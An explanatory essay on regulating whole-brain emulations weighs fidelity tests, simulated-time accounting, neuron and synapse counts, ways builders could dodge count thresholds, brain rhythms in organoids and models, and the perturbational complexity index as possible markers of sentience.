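Fidelity is the degree to which an emulation matches its original, and several groups want standard ways to measure it. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes tests at two levels. Some would compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary and how strongly cells synchronise in the simulated and real networks. Others would test behaviour, using the puzzles, memory tasks and language tests that psychologists give to people. The emulation should match the original's results even where those are poor, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading.

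An emulation's behaviour alone can be misleading. Carboncopies argues that the body in Eon's demonstration already contained routines for walking and grooming, so even a random signal from the brain model might have produced fly-like behaviour. It wants tests to examine the activity inside the model, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Linssen and Koene say there is no accepted battery of tests at either level, and Eon said in March 2026 that it was drafting its own fidelity framework. Carboncopies also says that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

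A high fidelity score would be useful evidence in a review. If a model matches a mouse very closely in both its internal workings and its behaviour, Sandberg's principle of treating it like a mouse has much more force. But a low score would not show that a model is safe. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, inaccurate emulations of people could suffer from mental disorders, including kinds that do not occur in nature. A mouse model whose pain circuit never switches off would be a poor copy of a healthy mouse and perhaps the worst one to create. What a high score implies also depends on what the builders copied, since a perfect emulation of a deeply anaesthetised brain would probably feel nothing.

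### What changes when the subject is software

Some parts of inspection are much easier in software, because an inspector can read every variable in an emulation at every step. The best recordings from living animals cover only about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a worm's neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and they are too slow to catch every spike. But an inspector may not understand the data from an emulation, because nobody can yet decode in general what a pattern of spikes means, as Linssen and Koene point out.

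A builder can also pause an emulation without destroying it. An embryologist who reaches the legal limit has to end the experiment for good, but an emulation team can save the state of its model, wait for the committee's decision, and resume from exactly the same point. A false alarm therefore does less harm, but a stop is also harder to enforce, since anyone with a copy of the saved file can continue the emulation elsewhere.

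Elapsed time needs a new definition for emulations. A simulation advances in small steps, and its simulated time is the number of steps multiplied by the length of each. A million steps of a tenth of a millisecond make 100 simulated seconds, whether the computer takes a minute or a week to run them. An emulation that runs at s times real speed for t clock hours simulates s × t hours, and n such copies simulate n × s × t hours in total.

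Suppose a laboratory runs 100 copies of a mouse emulation at 20 times real speed for three hours. Each copy simulates 60 hours, or two and a half days, and together they simulate 6,000 hours, or 250 days. A 14-day limit on clock time or on each copy's simulated time would not affect this experiment, but a 14-day limit on the total simulated time of all copies would stop it after about ten minutes. A network that runs 65 times slower than real time, like the human-sized one, would simulate only about five hours in two weeks.

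Now suppose the laboratory restores every copy to its original saved state after each simulated hour. The total is still 6,000 hours, but no copy has more than an hour of history since the starting point. The longest unbroken history is the better measure for a rule about what an emulation might learn or become, and restoring a copy resets it. The total is better for a rule about possible suffering, because an hour of pain has still occurred even if the emulation no longer remembers it. Neither figure measures how developed the emulation is, because an emulation copied from an adult is already an adult when it starts running.

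If two copies of an emulation start from the same state and receive identical inputs, and the program contains no randomness, they go through identical states. Philosophers disagree about whether the second copy would add any experience. A cautious rule would count both copies. This would rarely burden a laboratory, which would learn nothing new from an exact repeat and so has little reason to run one.

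Any measure a regulator adopts will depend on logs that the laboratory itself keeps. A mouse that someone has hurt may limp, or flinch the next time a hand comes near, but an emulation restored from a file saved before it was hurt shows no sign of the injury, so the logs are the only evidence.

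## Can the number of neurons or synapses set a gate?

A team knows how many neurons its model will have before running it, because it must set aside memory for them, whereas logs exist only once a run has started. An outsider can check the number by reading the file that defines the network, without interpreting any activity. A rule requiring a review for any model with more than a million neurons would be short and easy to enforce.

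### Counts in animals and tissue

Neuron counts for the usual laboratory animals are fairly well established. The worm, zebrafish and mouse figures below come from Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, and the fly figure comes from the FlyWire map. Zanichelli and colleagues put bees among the animals with fewer than a million neurons.

| System | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
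| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Neural organoid | Tens of thousands to a few million cells, not all of them neurons | Rarely counted |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | No full count |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | More than 50 million |
| Honeybee | Just under 1 million | No full count |
| Mouse | About 70 million | No full count |
| Human | About 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

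The synapse column has gaps because most of these brains have no complete wiring map. For the human brain, estimates differ tenfold. *The brain, solved* (Gawrylewski) gives about 100 trillion synapses, while *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004) gives 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 inputs each, or a thousand trillion synapses. A law would have to name a number, since "as many synapses as a human brain" could mean either estimate.

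Organoids, small tissues grown from stem cells to model part of the brain, are a reason to doubt that a count alone can set a gate. A large organoid can have more cells than a bee has neurons, but it has no body and usually no senses, and few people would think it more likely than a bee to feel anything.

### What the largest simulations contain

Simulations had reached the bottom row of that table by October 2005, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished a run with 100 billion neurons on 27 processors, according to a statement from his website that *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces. Simulating one second took 50 days. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, the human-sized network with estimated wiring mentioned earlier. In 2025, a Japanese and American team ran a model of the whole mouse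 cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, GeekWire reports. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest human-sized run.

| Run | Neurons and synapses | Neuron model | Speed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 100 billion; almost 1,000 trillion | Simple spiking | About 4.3 million times slower than real time | Produced alpha and gamma rhythms and moving clusters of active cells |
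| Digital Brain | 86 billion; 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 65 to 119 times slower | Imitated one person's brain scans, at rest and in a picture-rating task |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million; 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Up to 32 times slower | Showed that so detailed a model can run at this size |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion; 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Not stated | Produced different firing patterns for healthy and epileptic settings |

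None of the four can learn, because their synapses keep the same strength throughout. *large brain simulations* notes that Izhikevich included plasticity (lasting changes in the strength of connections) in a smaller version but left it out when he scaled up.

The Digital Brain shows that a higher neuron count may add little. Lu and colleagues tuned the synapses in a network of 200 million neurons so that its simulated blood-oxygen signals would match brain scans of one of the authors, then generated the network of 86 billion from the same statistics. The two networks produced highly consistent signals, although the second was 430 times the size of the first. At rest, the tuned model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the picture-rating task, the correlation was above 0.98 in the visual region that the team had fitted to the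 recordings, but averaged only 0.53 over the whole brain. Nobody could tell from these signals which network had produced them, so they are no evidence that the additional 85.8 billion neurons contributed anything.

CerebroSim regenerates its synapses as needed instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program uses a random-number generator to work out which neurons it connects to and how strongly. The same starting number always produces the same connections, so the network behaves as if it had 100 trillion permanent ones. In a test on under 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about 22% of the usual amount. The method works only because the synapses never change and follow statistical rules. Nobody could regenerate a scanned connectome this way, so a team that uses it to reach a huge synapse count has almost certainly not copied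 anyone's brain.

Large neuron counts are also getting easier to reach. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes an artificial test network of 860 million neurons, about twelve times as many as a mouse has, running on 30 computers. In 2012, IBM had already run 530 billion "neurons", six times the human number. According to Engadget, these were mathematical abstractions designed for useful computing at low cost, and IBM did not present them as a realistic brain.

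An auditor should also check the size of the network that was actually run. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that a German team had shown that a network of 20 billion neurons, the size of the human cortex, could run on the JUPITER supercomputer. That size was a projection. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran their test network on at most 1,024 graphics processors, which works out to about 230 million neurons. They estimated the requirements of larger networks by building a few pieces of them without simulating any activity.

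The Fugaku model has the smallest count of the four and by far the most detail in each cell, but it has no neuromodulators, such as dopamine, and only crude sensory input. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of its builders, told GeekWire that being able to run a model does not make it complete or accurate.

### Does a larger count make experience more likely?

One argument for basing a gate on the number of neurons is that larger networks can be in more states. If each neuron is either firing or silent, N neurons allow 2^N patterns, and a mind with many different experiences presumably needs many different patterns. But even the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans would allow about 10^91 patterns, far more than the worm could pass through in the lifetime of the universe. A random network also has as many possible patterns as a brain of the same size, so what matters must be how the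 patterns are organised.

A better argument is that some kinds of organisation may require a large network. Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, told New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones", as Tangermann reports. If experience depends on many specialised circuits sharing information, a network of 50 neurons is probably too small to have it. This supports a minimum size, but nobody knows what it is, and a network well above it may still lack the right organisation.

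A count also stays the same when experience stops and returns. A patient under deep general anaesthesia has as many neurons as when awake. A count is therefore at best evidence of what a system could experience in the right condition, not of whether it is experiencing anything now.

The human cerebellum creates a further difficulty. It helps to coordinate movement and has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet a few people are born without one. In 2015, Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China whose scans showed no cerebellum. She had been slow to walk and talk and was still unsteady on her feet, but she was plainly conscious and could report the dizziness and nausea that had brought her to hospital. *CORTEX* (2024) recounts how a Japanese team simulated a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. That model has about four-fifths as many neurons as a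 human brain, but it corresponds to a part that people can lack and still be conscious.

Defenders of counting can answer that a rule should count only the neurons that matter for experience. Such a rule might leave out the cerebellum, because its circuits work largely in parallel, with few of the loops that link areas of the cortex, and several theories hold that such loops are necessary for experience. This may well be right, but choosing which neurons to count requires a theory, and the main attraction of a count was that it didn't need one. A rule based on cortical neurons would also score every insect, fish and octopus at zero, since none has a cortex like ours.

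Their stronger answer is that the woman without a cerebellum still had about 17 billion neurons, far more than a mouse. Her case shows that neuron counts are a poor way to rank large brains, but not that a brain with a thousand neurons could feel anything.

Bees make a high threshold harder to defend. In 2011, Bateson and colleagues shook honeybees for a minute to imitate an attack on the hive. The bees became more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a sign of something unpleasant, much as anxious people interpret ambiguity. In 2022, Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heat when both feeders offered equally sweet sugar water, but tolerated it more often when the heated feeder was sweeter. This suggests that they weigh the heat against the reward rather than recoiling automatically. Neither result proves feeling, since an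 unconscious mechanism could in principle do the same weighing. Still, they are better evidence of feeling than any we have for the human-sized simulations, which have about 90,000 times as many neurons as a bee.

A threshold at the size of a mouse brain would therefore miss a bee emulation and catch the artificial network on 30 computers. Lowering it to include bees would catch many more networks with random wiring, so no single number avoids both errors.

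### Neuron counts as moral weights

A count might help estimate how much is at stake if a system feels anything, even if it is weak evidence of whether the system does. It would then affect M, the harm from a miss, but not p, the probability of sentience, in the inequality from the opening section. Some people who compare the welfare of different species use neuron counts in roughly this way. A chicken has far fewer neurons than a person, so they give its suffering less weight.

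Adam Shriver's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has tried to compare welfare across species, argues against relying on neuron counts. Animals with more neurons may be more intelligent, but that does not mean they suffer more from a burn, and there is no good evidence that pain becomes more intense with more neurons. Much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with feeling good or bad, and the parts responsible for that activity can differ greatly in size between species. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Weighting pain by neuron count would make an elephant's pain count three times as much as a person's.

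Shriver recommends against using neuron counts as the sole measure, but does not dismiss them entirely. The alternatives have problems too. Lists of behaviours depend on which ones researchers have looked for, while a count is at least hard to skew towards a favoured species. Scale also seems intuitively relevant at the extremes. If two copies of an emulation can suffer twice as much as one, perhaps a system with twice the neurons can also suffer more. But although a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, they don't work as separate fly brains, and most of the extra neurons may serve abilities other than feeling.

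The relation a regulator assumes between neuron count and harm would largely decide whether insect emulations ever got a review. Suppose that a miss with a human emulation is a million times as bad as a false alarm. Stopping for review is then worthwhile at a probability of sentience of about one in a million. If harm rises in proportion to the number of neurons, a miss with a fly emulation is only 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and stopping is worthwhile only if the probability of sentience is above 38%. If harm rises with the square root of the number of neurons, the threshold for the fly falls to about 0.08%. Nobody has evidence that favours one of these relations over the other.

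### Dodging the count

Builders can lower a model's neuron count without making the model simpler, because neurons vary in complexity. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports research suggesting that single human neurons can perform more complex calculations than other mammals' neurons can. In 2021 Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to copy a detailed model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed five to eight layers of simple units to do it well. A builder could do the reverse and replace many simple neurons with one complex neuron. According to Schons, a single simulated neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers.

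A project may also have no neurons to count. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reviews models that use a few equations to describe the average activity of a whole population of neurons, largely because simulating every spike takes so much computation. A builder could train an ordinary machine-learning network to reproduce what the hippocampus does and connect it to a model of the rest of the brain. The Stanford model of the human brain that The Transmitter describes would also learn from data, and it need not have any unit that corresponds to a neuron. It would be strange if a rule about brain models covered a random network on 30 computers but not the Stanford model.

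A regulator could instead count the biological neurons that a model is meant to represent. A hippocampus would then add the same number whether its builder simulated each cell or trained a substitute. But some very simple models would score extremely high. For example, a set of equations for 80 brain regions that can run on a laptop would count as 86 billion neurons.

Developers could also avoid a threshold by splitting a project into parts. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) describes a machine that combines silicon chips with living human neurons. Sixteen million is more than any insect has, but each unit has only about 800,000, slightly fewer than a bee. The relevant figure depends on whether the units exchange signals and how quickly. Software is easier to divide than living tissue, and a team could run a mouse brain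 as 100 programs of 700,000 neurons each, passing spikes between them over a network. A sensible rule would add together all the parts that affect one another during a run, even if they are on different machines or belong to different companies. It would still need a cut-off for weak links, or two models that exchanged one message a day would count as a single brain.

The Digital Brain suggests a subtler way to avoid a threshold. Its network of 200 million neurons gave much the same signals as the full one, so a team facing a threshold of a billion neurons could run the smaller version and lose little for some purposes. That isn't necessarily cheating, and it might even be the more responsible choice. But if the two versions are alike in the ways that matter for experience, the rule would treat them differently for no good reason.

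### Neurons, synapses or operations

Counting synapses avoids some of these problems. In the Digital Brain, a cerebellar neuron has on average a tenth as many inputs as a neuron elsewhere, so the cerebellum has 80% of the neurons but just under 30% of the synapses. A synapse count is also a better measure of how much the parts of a network can affect one another. But the count is easier to inflate, and synapses are easier to hide. A builder can add millions with a strength of zero, or merge 20 contacts between the same two cells into one strong connection, as the fly model effectively does. An inspector who looked for stored synapses in CerebroSim would find hardly any. A higher count also doesn't mean a more mature brain, since a toddler's cortex has more synapses than an adult's.

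Operations per simulated second measure how much arithmetic the computer performs to move the model forward by one second of its own time. Furber gives a simple way to estimate the synaptic part of this work:

synaptic events per second = neurons × inputs per neuron × average firing rate

Multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 inputs each and a few tens of spikes a second gives somewhat more than 10^16 operations a second. This leaves out the work inside each neuron, which can account for most of the computation in a detailed model. Feng and colleagues estimate that the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex performed 7.3 quadrillion operations per second of clock time. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, and so required about 2.3 × 10^17 operations. Schons estimates that a simulated neuron usually needs between one and ten million operations a second, so a human-sized network of 86 billion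 neurons would need between 0.9 × 10^17 and 8.6 × 10^17. That is about as many as the mouse cortex simulation required, although the human-sized network has at least 8,600 times as many neurons.

The number of operations therefore captures detail that a neuron count misses, and it also applies to a trained network with no neurons. But it is harder to predict because it depends on how active the network is. When the average firing rate in the Digital Brain rose from about 7 to 30 spikes a second, the time needed to simulate one second rose from 65 to 119 seconds. Better programming can also reduce the number of operations without changing the model, and a weather forecast may need as many operations as a brain simulation.

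A regulator would still need the total simulated time of all copies, which none of the three measures captures. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, say that modellers hope for a hundredfold speed-up. Such a speed-up would leave all three measures unchanged.

### Using a count to decide who reports

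The number of neurons or synapses in an emulation is too loosely connected to experience to justify stopping a project, but a regulator could use it to decide which projects must be reported. A false alarm would then take someone an hour to fill out a form, so the regulator could set the threshold low even though most of the reported networks will feel nothing.

One option is to require a report for any model with more than 100,000 neurons, and for any model that represents at least 90% of an animal's nervous system, however few neurons it has. The fly model would meet both criteria, and a complete worm emulation would meet the second. A model of part of the mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 neurons, which Schons mentions, would be exempt. The macaque cortex model that Golosio and colleagues use as a test, with 4.1 million neurons, would require a report. The report should state the number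 of neurons simulated and the number represented, how detailed each neuron is, whether the wiring comes from a real brain or is generated from statistical rules, whether synapses can change, and how many copies will run and for how long.

The regulator should not treat a low count as proof of safety. If teams could skip every later check by staying under 100,000 neurons, they would have a reason to build the most elaborate 99,000-neuron model they could.

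## What can the electrical activity of a simulated brain show?

Deep anaesthesia changes the electrical activity of a patient's brain but not the number of neurons. Electrodes on the scalp of an awake adult mostly pick up small, fast, irregular waves. In deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, the waves become large and slow. An emulation has no activity until someone runs it, and level 3 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap requires the activity to be brain-like. A regulator might therefore look for a landmark in the activity.

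### Rhythms in organoids

A result from organoids made this idea prominent. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids*, began with induced pluripotent stem cells, which biologists make by returning adult cells to an embryo-like state. The cells clumped into floating balls, and over about a month the team used growth factors and other chemicals to steer them towards becoming cortex. At six weeks the team placed two or three organoids in each well of a plate, over 64 small electrodes in the well's floor. From week eight it recorded four minutes of activity once a week.

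At two months the organoids were silent most of the time, with a burst of firing across the whole well about every 20 seconds. From four months a second peak followed the first after 300 to 500 ms, and by six months many bursts contained a series of peaks, two or three per second. This kind of rhythmic rise and fall in the activity of many neurons is called a neural oscillation. The gaps between bursts were almost identical at two months, but they became less regular after six months, and by ten months they were about as irregular as the clicks of a Geiger counter.

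When the team used drugs to block the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, the bursts stopped. When it blocked the inhibitory transmitter GABA, the first peak of each burst remained but the later peaks disappeared. A burst therefore needs only excitation, but the rhythm within it also needs inhibition.

The team then compared the organoids with premature babies, using 567 sets of measurements from the electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of brain activity from the scalp) of 39 infants aged 24 to 38 weeks. Like the organoids, these babies have bursts of brain activity separated by quiet. The team chose 12 features that it could calculate for both groups, mostly describing the timing and length of bursts, and trained a regression model to predict a baby's age from them. It then applied the model to the organoid data without retraining it. The predictions were poor for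 organoids younger than 25 weeks, but after that the average predicted age rose roughly in step with the organoids' actual age.

Headlines about lab-grown brains with activity like that of premature babies went well beyond the findings. The number of bursts per hour matched closely, but the typical length of a burst did not. The babies' ages were also counted from the mother's last period and the cultures' ages from their first day, so an exact match in weeks means little. And since the model had learned only from babies, it had to assign an age to every recording, even one from something quite unlike a baby's brain.

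In one control test, the team tried the model on cultured cells from human fetal brains, and the predicted age did not track the real age. Tissue from human brains failed a test that the organoids passed, so passing can't simply mean that a tissue is like a human brain.

Trujillo and colleagues did not claim that their organoids work like a baby's cortex. Alysson Muotri, one of the senior researchers, said in a UC San Diego statement that "we don't yet have a way to even measure consciousness or sentience." Some later reviews describe the work less carefully. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* cites it as showing that six-month-old organoids have activity resembling that of mid-to-late-stage fetuses, but the age model had only just begun to work at six months, or about 26 weeks.

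Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids?* raises the more basic objection that the organoids' rhythm, at two or three peaks per second, is closest to the adult delta wave, which is typical of deep sleep and unconsciousness. An organoid also lacks the pathways that wake the cortex, so even a perfectly developed one might stay in something like permanent sleep. If so, a stronger rhythm would be evidence of more mature tissue but not of experience.

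Recent work makes these rhythms look even less special. Pré, Cazares and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological manipulation of nested oscillations in human iPSC-derived 2D neuronal networks*, grew human neurons in flat layers and saw similar nested rhythms in the delta, theta and alpha bands (1 to 13 cycles per second) within three to four weeks of plating. Raising the share of inhibitory neurons made the rhythms appear sooner. The rhythms don't always appear. *Electrophysiological development and functional plasticity in dissociated human cerebral organoids* reports that only two of three batches of neurons from organoids of a single cell line developed bursts across the network. A rule based on oscillations would have covered the flat layers and those two batches, but not the third.

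### When a fetal brain becomes active

The comparison with premature babies attracted attention because many scientists think experience may begin around that age. Fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, reach a temporary layer under the cortex around 20 weeks of pregnancy and start to grow into the cortex itself at about 24. Without these fibres, signals from the eyes or skin have no normal route to the cortex.

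The cortex becomes active at about the same time. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes work on slices of fetal cortex in which neurons produced no spikes at 23 weeks, but those in the deeper layers could fire at 26. Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability*, describe large bursts of activity in babies born early, with relative quiet between them. According to *Emergence of mature cortical activity in wakefulness and sleep*, waking and the two main kinds of sleep first have distinct patterns of activity at 31 to 34 weeks, when a baby may be awake as little as 2% of the time. Complete silences in the activity disappear towards full term, and by 40 weeks babies have regular waking periods organised around feeds.

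These dates do not establish when experience begins. In 2005 Lee and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that a fetus probably cannot feel pain before 29 or 30 weeks. In 2020 Derbyshire and Bockmann argued that a simple, unreflective kind of pain might be possible from as early as 12 weeks, before the thalamus has any lasting connection to the cortex. Mellor and colleagues have argued for a much later date because they think chemicals in the womb keep the fetus in a sleep-like state until birth. The disputed range therefore runs from 12 weeks to about 40, and people who agree about when each kind of activity appears can still disagree about which kind matters.

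An older proposal tried to avoid that dispute. Doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death, so by symmetry a person's life might begin when brain function does. In 1985 the physician John Goldenring defended this "brain life" view and put the starting point at eight weeks. A year later Gary Gertler used similar reasoning in a law review to put it between 22 and 24 weeks, when the cortex begins to work. They reached different dates because brain function starts in stages. The symmetry would be even less helpful for emulation, where activity starts with the first simulated spike of the first run.

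### Why rhythms are cheap

Two groups of neurons connected in a loop are enough to produce a rhythm. Excitatory cells drive inhibitory cells, which then quieten the excitatory cells. With less excitation, the inhibitory cells fall quiet too, and the excitatory cells recover and start the cycle again. The rhythm depends on the inhibition arriving slightly too late to hold the activity steady.

A small calculation shows the effect. Let E be the firing rate of the excitatory group and I that of the inhibitory group, in spikes per second, and update both at each step:

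Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ + 10 − b × Iₜ

Iₜ₊₁ = Eₜ

The 10 is a constant input from outside, and b is the strength of the inhibition. If b is 1, E starts at 15 and I starts at 10, the excitatory rate goes 15, 15, 10, 5, 5, 10 and back to 15, and this cycle repeats forever. The inhibitory rate follows one step behind. If each step lasts 4 ms, the rhythm runs at about 42 cycles per second, which is in the gamma band that neuroscientists often associate with attention and perception. If each step lasts 20 ms, it runs at about eight cycles per second, which is in the alpha band that is prominent in relaxed people with their eyes closed.

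The value of b determines whether the rhythm lasts. At 0.8, the swings shrink by about 11% per step, and both rates settle at 12.5. At 1.2, they grow by about 10% per step until the excitatory cells stop firing in each cycle, which prevents further growth. These two equations produce a gamma rhythm, even though nobody would think they feel anything.

Networks of spiking neurons behave in a similar way. In 2000, Nicolas Brunel analysed a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the type used in the fly model. He simulated 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons, each receiving random connections from 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. An excitatory spike raised the target neuron's voltage by 0.1 mV, and an inhibitory spike lowered it by g times as much. If every neuron fires once, each neuron therefore gains 100 mV and loses 25 × g mV, so the two effects cancel when g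 is 4. When g is 3, excitation is stronger than inhibition, and the neurons fire nearly in lockstep at very high rates. When g is 5, with the same external input, they fire irregularly and mostly out of step, much as neurons do in an awake cortex.

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent brains, found such a switch in a far more detailed model, a reconstructed piece of young rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The switch depended on the amount of calcium outside the cells, which affects how reliably synapses pass on a spike. At the calcium level common in laboratory dishes, the whole circuit burst together about once a second. At a lower level, closer to that in a living brain, the firing became irregular.

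If a rule treated either pattern as a landmark, a team could cross it in either direction by changing one number, perhaps without noticing. In *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025), Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues wanted their model of a human brain to have an alpha rhythm, so they cut the factor that sets the speed of its equations from 1.0 to 0.6. The model then had its main peak at 11.7 cycles per second. That peak must have been at about 19.5 before, well outside the alpha band. This was a reasonable way to tune a model, but it cannot have changed whether the model has experience.

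Any laboratory can calculate the strength of an oscillation, though a regulator would have to set a frequency band and a minimum strength. But strong oscillations are a poor guide to consciousness. In people, the clearest rhythms tend to occur in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and during some seizures, so a rule based on strong rhythms could trigger oversight most often when a brain was least likely to be conscious.

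### Measuring the response to a pulse

The alternative is to disturb the brain and record what happens next. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that did this in people using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a brief pulse from a magnetic coil held against the head activates a patch of cortex. In waking people, the pulse set off a chain of activity in nearby and distant areas. In deep sleep, the first response was stronger but died out without spreading.

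The perturbational complexity index (PCI) quantifies this difference. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries et al., 2013) bases the index on the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated, meaning that its areas affect one another, and differentiated, meaning that they do not all do the same thing. PCI should therefore be high only when a response is both widespread and varied.

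To calculate the perturbational complexity index, researchers deliver about 200 magnetic pulses to one spot, record the EEG from 60 electrodes, and average the responses so that unrelated activity cancels out. They then estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals during the first 300 ms after the pulse. For each part at each moment, they enter a 1 in a table if the activity differs significantly from the activity before the pulse, and a 0 if it does not. Finally, they use Lempel–Ziv complexity to measure how compressible the table is.

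The compression works by cutting the table into "words". The computer reads the digits from left to right and ends a word as soon as the digits in it form a sequence that has not occurred before. The fewer words it needs, the more repetitive the table. Here are three invented responses, each recorded at four sites at four moments:

| Response | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
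| Local | 0110 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 4 |
| Uniform | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | 4 |
| Varied | 0100 | 1110 | 0011 | 0101 | 7 |

The uniform response divides into 0, 1, 10 and 011001100110, because the last twelve digits repeat the earlier pattern. The varied response divides into 0, 1, 00, 11, 1000, 1101 and 01. Both responses contain eight ones, so the extra words in the varied response come from the arrangement of the activity, not its amount.

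The last step corrects for the size of the table and the share of ones:

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H), where H = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂ (1 − q)

Here c is the number of words, L is the number of digits and q is the share of ones. For a large table of random digits, the result would be close to 1. Sixteen digits are too few for the correction to work properly (it would give the local response a slightly higher score than the varied one), but real tables are far bigger.

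### How well PCI works in people

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI from 208 recording sessions with 52 people.

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Lighter propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
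| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In healthy people, PCI was at most 0.31 when they were unconscious and at least 0.44 when they were awake. Locked-in patients, who were fully aware but could communicate only with their eyes, had scores like those of awake healthy people. One volunteer scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep and reported a dream on waking. In 2015, Sarasso and colleagues tested ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but often dreaming vividly. Their volunteers' PCI stayed high under ketamine but fell under propofol and xenon, so PCI seems to track experience and not just the ability to respond.

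*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) set a cut-off at 0.31, using 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious. The cut-off separated conscious from unconscious states in this group without error, partly because the researchers had chosen it to fit the same group. When they applied it to new patients, 36 of 38 who were minimally conscious scored above it, but so did 9 of 43 in a vegetative state. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reported similar results in 24 patients. The index detected 92% of those who were minimally conscious, and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients also scored above the cut-off.

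The high scores in unresponsive patients could be false alarms, or they could come from people who are conscious but cannot show it. The second reading has some indirect support, since *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* reports that a faster version of the index helps predict which patients will recover consciousness. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI may be wrong if the pulse lands on damaged cortex, and it means nothing if the pulse produces no response.

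PCI does much better on the tracking test than any count or rhythm. It changes when experience comes and goes in the same person, both in sleep and under several drugs that act in different ways. But all of this evidence comes from human brains.

### PCI in models and organoids

A simulated brain is in some ways easier to study than a patient's, because researchers don't need a magnetic coil or have to guess which part of the cortex a signal came from. Researchers measured the complexity of simulated responses before the perturbational complexity index (PCI) existed. *On the Dynamical Complexity of Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2008) describes networks of eight clusters that were silent until one injected spike set off self-sustaining activity, and applies two other measures of complexity to that activity.

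Gaglioti and colleagues applied PCI to a model of the whole human brain. The model has 998 nodes, each standing for a patch of cortex, with connections based on brain scans. Three equations describe the average activity in each node, so the model contains no individual neurons. With its standard settings, the model had its main rhythm at 21.6 cycles per second, and a 2 ms pulse produced a limited response. With tuned settings, the same pulse set off complex activity that spread much further, like the response of a healthy waking brain.

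Both versions had the same nodes and wiring. If high perturbational complexity were enough for experience, the tuned version, a system of about 3,000 equations, would be a candidate for it. It is more plausible, though one could accept that conclusion, that PCI separates conscious from unconscious states in a brain that already meets the other requirements for experience. An averaged model may lack most of those requirements and still produce the right pattern of responses.

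Living slices of cortex raise a similar doubt. Destexhe and colleagues describe slices that, left alone in a dish, alternate between activity and silence much as the cortex does in deep sleep. When researchers add noradrenaline and a drug that acts like acetylcholine, the pattern becomes more like waking and a version of PCI adapted for slices rises, but few people would say that the slice had woken up. A simulated slice, with neurons on a 50-by-50 grid, reproduces the effect. The complexity is greatest when fast inhibition is near its natural strength. Much weaker inhibition makes the cells all fire together, and much stronger inhibition stops the response from spreading.

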